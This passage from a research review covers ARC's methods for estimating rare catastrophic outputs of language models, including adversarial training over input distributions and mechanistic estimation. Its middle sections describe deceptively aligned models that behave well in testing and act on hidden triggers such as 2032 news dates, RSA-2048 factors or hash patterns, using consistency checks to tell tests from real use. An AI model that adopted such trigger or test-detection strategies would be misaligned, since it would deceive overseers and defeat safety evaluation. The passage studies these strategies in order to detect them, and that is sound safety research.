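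Their scoring also hid some failures. The error measure is undefined when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in deployment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaced the error measure with one that accepts zeros and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. On the same tests, both importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's method, which searches the model's internal activity instead of its inputs, usually beat extrapolation when the two kinds of error counted about equally, but extrapolation won when underestimates counted for much more, because it tends to overestimate.

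For a safety bound, a false zero is the worst error, because zero divided by any coverage is still zero. This favours methods that overestimate, but only up to a point, because an overestimate has the same effect as a false alarm. The reference values are also imprecise for the rarest tokens. At a true probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion runs of the model would produce only about four hits on average, which gives a relative standard error of roughly 48%.

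The choice of D also changes the tail probability, as Eshra and colleagues' measurements of very long replies show. Their method, RARETRAP, builds its prompts from a surrogate model, and changing the surrogate changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. With the small model Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate for all ten openly available models, the chance of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.0013 to 1.

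Eshra and colleagues also measured how often replies became extremely repetitive. For two recent models they compared two small surrogates.

| Model and behaviour | Qwen3-0.6B surrogate | Qwen2.5-0.5B surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, very long reply | 0.0013 | 0.0067 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, repetitive reply | 0.057 | 0.0061 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, very long reply | 0.072 | 0.086 |
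| Qwen3.8-27B, repetitive reply | 0.050 | 0.0009 |

For Nemotron, the same change of surrogate makes very long replies five times more likely and repetitive replies nine times less likely. Testers therefore cannot pick the harsher distribution to be safe, because which one is harsher depends on the behaviour being tested. The way RARETRAP converts random numbers into tokens also affects the results. For an older Nemotron model, a different conversion with the same surrogate and random numbers cut the median reply length from the limit of 20,003 tokens to 592.

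Eshra and colleagues do not present their distributions as representative of real use. The distributions also lack the width that the coverage inequality requires, because each 40-token prompt comes from a single draw of 200 random numbers, and nothing guarantees that an ordinary question could appear. Many of the prompts are odd enough to trigger other defences. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts.

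### Choosing D to make the model fail

Developers need not settle on one distribution in advance. ARC's 2025 scheme searches for the distribution on which catastrophe is most likely while training the model to make it less likely:

minimise over M the maximum over D of P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D.

If the search could reach every distribution D and find the true maximum, this method would be ordinary adversarial training, because the worst D puts all its probability on one catastrophic input. The method goes beyond adversarial training when the attacker cannot find such an input but can find a distribution that occasionally produces one. Suppose the best distribution found so far produces a catastrophic input once in 10¹² draws. A red team that tests a million draws sees no failures, so it has nothing to train on. An estimator that uses the model's internals could still return 10⁻¹²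 and show which small changes to the weights would reduce that probability.

Xu gives a simple version in which D is a Gaussian distribution over the network's inputs, treated as vectors. The attacker adjusts D's mean and spread to raise the estimated probability of catastrophe, and the developers adjust M to lower it. Wu and Hilton point out that reducing an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, because it means finding bad inputs and training on them. An estimator based on extrapolation needs no bad inputs, so it could provide a training signal even when a red team finds none.

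Searching over many distributions also gives a better bound than using a single wide one. If the maximum risk over all the distributions considered is t, and at least one of them covers Q with coverage e, the deployment risk is at most t/e, even if the developers do not know which one it is. But this requires the true maximum. An attacker who fails to find the worst distribution also gets a low estimate of t, so, as with red-teaming on individual inputs, the developers do not know what the search has missed.

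Matolcsi doubts that attackers could do this job well. It seems very hard to describe a complex distribution in which every sample is a realistic input, and harder still to predict that a model might misbehave on it without being able to give a single example. He also worries about training against an imperfect estimator, because the estimate can fall either when the model becomes safer or when training produces a model whose risk the estimator underestimates. He still thinks that the estimate could be a useful quantity to minimize, even if it isn't treated as the real probability of a catastrophe, and he considers empirical work with much simpler tools promising.

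The scheme still lacks a suitable estimator. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, one of ARC's best results so far is an algorithm that beats sampling for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network, when the inputs are Gaussian and performance is averaged over possible weights. A trained language model is much harder because its weights are far from random. In a footnote to *ARC progress update* (2025), Eric Neyman notes that the search over D must also be able to describe distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from, because the input that sets off a catastrophe may be one that nobody can yet construct.

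## Inputs the model may recognise but testers cannot produce

A wide reference distribution D protects against a catastrophic input only if it gives that input some probability. Xu describes a case in which it may give none. The case needs four assumptions:

1. The model has harmful aims, and it behaves well while it believes that its developers are training or testing it.
2. It expects to meet a particular input x in deployment, and x would be a good opportunity to act on those aims.
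3. It can recognise x, and it behaves well on everything else.
4. The testers do not know about x, or they know about it but cannot construct it.

An estimate can then be exactly right on D and close to zero, while the risk in deployment equals the probability that x appears.

### A model that waits

The Alignment Research Center calls deceptive alignment a special case of distribution shift. It is an especially bad case, because the model's behaviour depends on the shift itself. Suppose the model starts with even odds on whether it is in testing or deployment, and acts only when an input raises the odds of deployment to at least a million to one. By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the density ratio Q(x)/D(x), where Q is the deployment distribution. If the model judges the ratio correctly, every input in B, its set of catastrophic inputs, is at least a million times likelier in deployment than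 in testing, so

P_D(B) ≤ P_Q(B)/10⁶.

The shift therefore moves probability onto B, much as in the worst-case bounds.

Hilton gives the example of a model that checks, on every input, whether it is 2032 yet by looking at the dates on any newspaper articles in the prompt. It does what its developers want unless the dates indicate that 2032 has arrived, in which case it does something completely different. Testers could change the dates on old articles, but an intelligent model could probably detect that other details did not fit.

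Cryptography can make triggers harder to produce. Neyman imagines a model that acts catastrophically when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. The model can check a pair of factors with one multiplication, but testers who cannot factor the number cannot write the prompt. A random 1,024-bit guess has about a 1 in 10³⁰⁸ chance of being one of the primes. Xu suggests that a model might choose this kind of puzzle because it expects someone to solve it eventually. The solution would be excellent evidence that the prompt did not come from the original testers.

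Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that AI systems are "already fully aware that they are being evaluated". According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving system are also weakening. Neither point is evidence of deception, and a model that was equally suspicious in real use could not use its suspicion to recognise a test. But developers can hardly assume that models cannot tell their tests from real use.

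### Mistakes in testing

Xu mainly hopes to measure how often a deceptive model mistakes a test for a real opportunity. This rate is P_D(B) in the calculation above. It is at most one in a million, and would be lower for a model that required stronger evidence, so red-teaming might never find such a mistake.

The estimate only has to be accurate enough to separate a deceptive model from a benign one. Suppose the deceptive model errs on one test input in 10¹², while a benign model would take a catastrophic action by accident on one in 10³⁰. An estimator that was wrong by a factor of a million in either direction would still give at least 10⁻¹⁸ for the deceptive model and at most 10⁻²⁴ for the benign one.

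This hope is reasonable for the 2032 model, which weighs evidence that a lucky forgery could match. It is much weaker for RSA-2048, because a model that checks the factors by multiplying them will almost never misjudge them. If the testers' prompts contain only random guesses at the factors, the deceptive model's catastrophe rate is around 10⁻³⁰⁸, and the catastrophe detector's false alarms would far outnumber real catastrophes.

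### Randomising what the testers do not know

To fool the 2032 model, testers would need to know who is president in 2032. Hilton suggests filling in the name and other uncertain details at random, hoping that some combination would convince the model.

Suppose a fake article has three blanks, each with 1,000 candidates of which one is right. Filling the blanks at random then produces a convincing article about once in a billion draws. Hilton imagines an estimator that finds three neurons in the model, each checking one detail, and determines that all three firing together would lead to the catastrophe, without identifying what makes any of them fire. As in ARC's three-condition example, each neuron's firing rate can be measured separately, here with about 10,000 runs instead of a billion.

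A listener asked whether the probability matters here, since the useful discovery is that the model contains a "2032" feature. Hilton replied that the algorithm searches for such combinations because it has to estimate the probability, and that developers can then select against models that have them.

Another listener doubted that testers would think of the right distribution, and mentioned the human taste for ice cream as something nobody would have predicted. Hilton's method answers only part of this objection. It works when the testers know which blanks to leave and have the right answer on their lists. If the model's trigger is a kind of event that nobody listed, that event has zero probability under D, however many presidents the testers try.

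A listener also asked Hilton why an ordinary distribution should represent an adversarial one. This is even harder to justify when the model is deceptive. A jailbreaker has to find whatever weaknesses the model happens to have, whereas a deceptive model avoids misbehaving on any distribution it recognises as a test. Developers would therefore see a low probability of misbehaviour on D whether the model was safe or had merely recognised D.

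### Distributions that nobody can sample

Testers may be able to describe inputs that they cannot produce. Hilton's example is the distribution of inputs that a cryptographic hash function turns into a long string of zeros. Finding an input whose hash begins with 100 zero bits takes about 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰, attempts. If the model acts catastrophically on exactly those inputs, its tail probability is about 10⁻³⁰ on ordinary text and 1 on the distribution restricted to those inputs. An estimator could work this out without an example input, because the description guarantees that the model's check of the hash will succeed.

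For RSA-2048, the description would be "prompts that contain two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048". Neyman wants the search for bad distributions to include ones like this, so that developers can train the behaviour away without factoring the number. Christiano draws the same contrast in a comment on *Returning to ARC*. Developers could adjust the training process and hope that the model generalises well, but ARC would rather have the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) include what the model would do under conditions that nobody can create in the laboratory.

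These are conditional probabilities, so the deployment risk also depends on how likely the condition is. If there is a 1% chance that someone publishes the factors and the model sees them, the risk from this trigger is 1%. But a safe assistant should have a tail probability near zero even on prompts that contain the factors, so a value of 1 is enough to reject the model, however unlikely the factorisation is. Unlike every other method for widening D, this removes much of the dependence on Q.

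Someone or something has to supply the description, which is difficult because the solution to any of countless puzzles could be the trigger. Testers who guessed the wrong puzzle would learn nothing. The weights must contain some version of the check, so the information is there in principle. But Hilton concedes that there may be no efficient way to tell whether a network contains a backdoor (a hidden trigger for unusual behaviour) without a hint that points to it.

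### Matching what the model knows

For inputs that the testers cannot even describe, Xu wants the estimator to understand the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does. If the model has predicted what a future prompt will look like, perhaps from "arcane sociological principles", the estimate should use the same prediction.

Xu connects this with eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people cannot check the answer. In ARC's standard example, developers train an AI to guard a diamond by rewarding it when the diamond appears to be safe. A thief could tamper with the sensors and take the diamond while it still appeared safe, and the developers have no examples of sophisticated tampering to train on. Xu proposes estimating the probability of tampering that a detector would catch. Even a skilled thief might be detected once in a trillion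 attempts, and training the AI to reduce that probability might also protect the diamond from undetected tampering.

An estimator could arguably keep up with the model. Suppose the model acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a logical formula with 200 clauses, and a random input satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. Computing the exact share of inputs that satisfy such a formula is infeasible in general. But if someone picked the formula at random, (7/8)²⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹², is the correct average share over the formulas they might have picked. If training selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it, this figure could be wildly wrong. But the information needed to correct it was then available during training, which the developers had enough compute to run. Xu therefore hopes to build the estimate in parallel with the model, starting from the assumption that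 the weights are random and adding whatever information training uses to change them.

This argument works for triggers that training stored in the weights. It seems weaker for a plan the model forms after release by reasoning about news it has just read, because training would not have stored that plan.

Christiano says ARC is trying to separate learning hypotheses about the world, which have to generalise well, from analysing how a model behaves if those hypotheses are true. D would then come from the learned hypotheses. This separation is sensible, but if the model predicts x and the learned hypotheses do not, the estimate will still omit x.

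### Five checks with one cause

A commenter on Xu's post raised an objection that affects most of these replies. Suppose a model plans to misbehave once someone has factored RSA-2048, and it runs five consistency checks to make sure nobody is fooling it. Suppose also that each check passes on 1 input in 100. An estimator that treats the checks as independent puts the probability that all five pass at (1/100)⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. But if all five pass whenever the factorisation is real, and none passes otherwise, the true probability is 1 in 100. The estimate is then 100 million times too low, and each further check would lower it by another factor of 100.

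If testers could sample from this distribution, a few hundred draws would expose the problem. The objection matters for distributions that testers can describe but not sample from, such as one in which news of the factorisation appears in 1 prompt in 100. It also applies beyond exotic triggers because, as the commenter pointed out, networks often combine many pieces of evidence that share a single cause.

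Testers can avoid this error by choosing the president's name and the other details independently. The clues are then independent under D, so multiplying their probabilities is correct. But in the real 2032 the clues will all agree, and nearly every up-to-date prompt could trigger the model. D is therefore a poor guide to Q, where the clues share a common cause.

Missing a correlation can also make an estimate too high. A model might invent fake bioweapon instructions for a science-fiction story but never give real ones. To get the probability right, the estimator has to capture how the model distinguishes instructions that would work from those that wouldn't.

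Xu's post gives a small example of the same failure. The first layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x), which is "yes" for half of all inputs. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two answers match, which they always do. A method that models one layer at a time does not keep track of how the first answer was computed, so it treats the two answers as independent and estimates the probability of a 1 as one half. Xu's remedy is to recognise that both layers do the same computation, which requires modelling the whole network together.

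Xu's broader answer was that an estimator should track the correlations that training selected and treat the rest as random, using about as much compute as training did. The commenter granted that this was not impossible, since gradient descent, a purely algorithmic process, had produced the model's understanding, but thought it fairly unlikely to succeed. Xu agreed that it was "not that likely that everything pans out as hoped". He was open to a fallback in which researchers learn some of the structure from experiments and use an algorithm only to produce the final estimate.

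### How far structure-based estimation has come

ARC's current work rests on a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, for any network and any number of samples N, some algorithm can use a suitable explanation of the network's structure to estimate its average output "mechanistically", about as accurately as N random samples would and in about the same time. The explanation can be roughly as long as the list of weights and doesn't have to be human-readable.

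ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but Neyman gives an example. Suppose the known structure of a network suggests an average output of one half, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 test inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic algorithm would use 1 for those 100 inputs and keep one half for all the others, until there was a reason to expect the network to output 1 on those too.

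An algorithm that only matched sampling would be useless for a one-in-a-trillion trigger, because a sampling estimate would almost always be zero. ARC expects that an algorithm that matched sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. The basic conjecture is only that an explanation exists. The version that matters for hidden triggers, "train and explain", adds that an algorithm running alongside training could find the explanation with similar resources.

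By late 2025, ARC had an algorithm that seemed to beat sampling on wide networks with random weights. It had also made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights, the first random and the second trained. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives the full result for random networks. Its algorithm starts with the averages and correlations of the inputs and calculates, without running the network, how each layer changes them, along with higher-order statistics that measure departures from a Gaussian distribution.

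In networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four layers of the same width, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, they were less efficient than sampling when they tracked the highest-order statistics. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

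The team also tested rare events, defined as a final value above 3, on networks with four hidden layers. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the algorithm's typical error was below 30% for events with a probability of about 2 in a million. It remained better than all the alternatives down to probabilities of nearly 2 in 100 million.

This is progress on estimating small probabilities, but a random network lacks the concealed check that makes the deceptive model hard to assess. The algorithm can safely treat what it doesn't track in a random network as noise, but in a deceptive model the untracked part may be the trigger. The inputs were also Gaussian, so the input distribution D was known exactly. Wu and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem, along with input distributions available only as samples, and developers have only samples of their users' requests.

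The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder. Training can make particular high-order statistics important, so the algorithm would need extra input specifying which ones to track. ARC thinks that if this worked for the most advanced models, it should reveal deceptive alignment during training, even in a model that behaved well on every training input.

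ARC also ran a public contest in 2026 for predicting a network's average activations from its weights more accurately than running the network many times would. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes an entry that carries a small set of statistics through 32 layers and uses a learned correction.

A usable estimator would have to handle much more than a single pass through a network. A listener pointed out to Hilton that real threats would probably involve long interactions. Hilton agreed that the method would have to work for a model that runs a Python program and reads the result, and called this "scarily ambitious".

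Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network. In the comments on his post, he says that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
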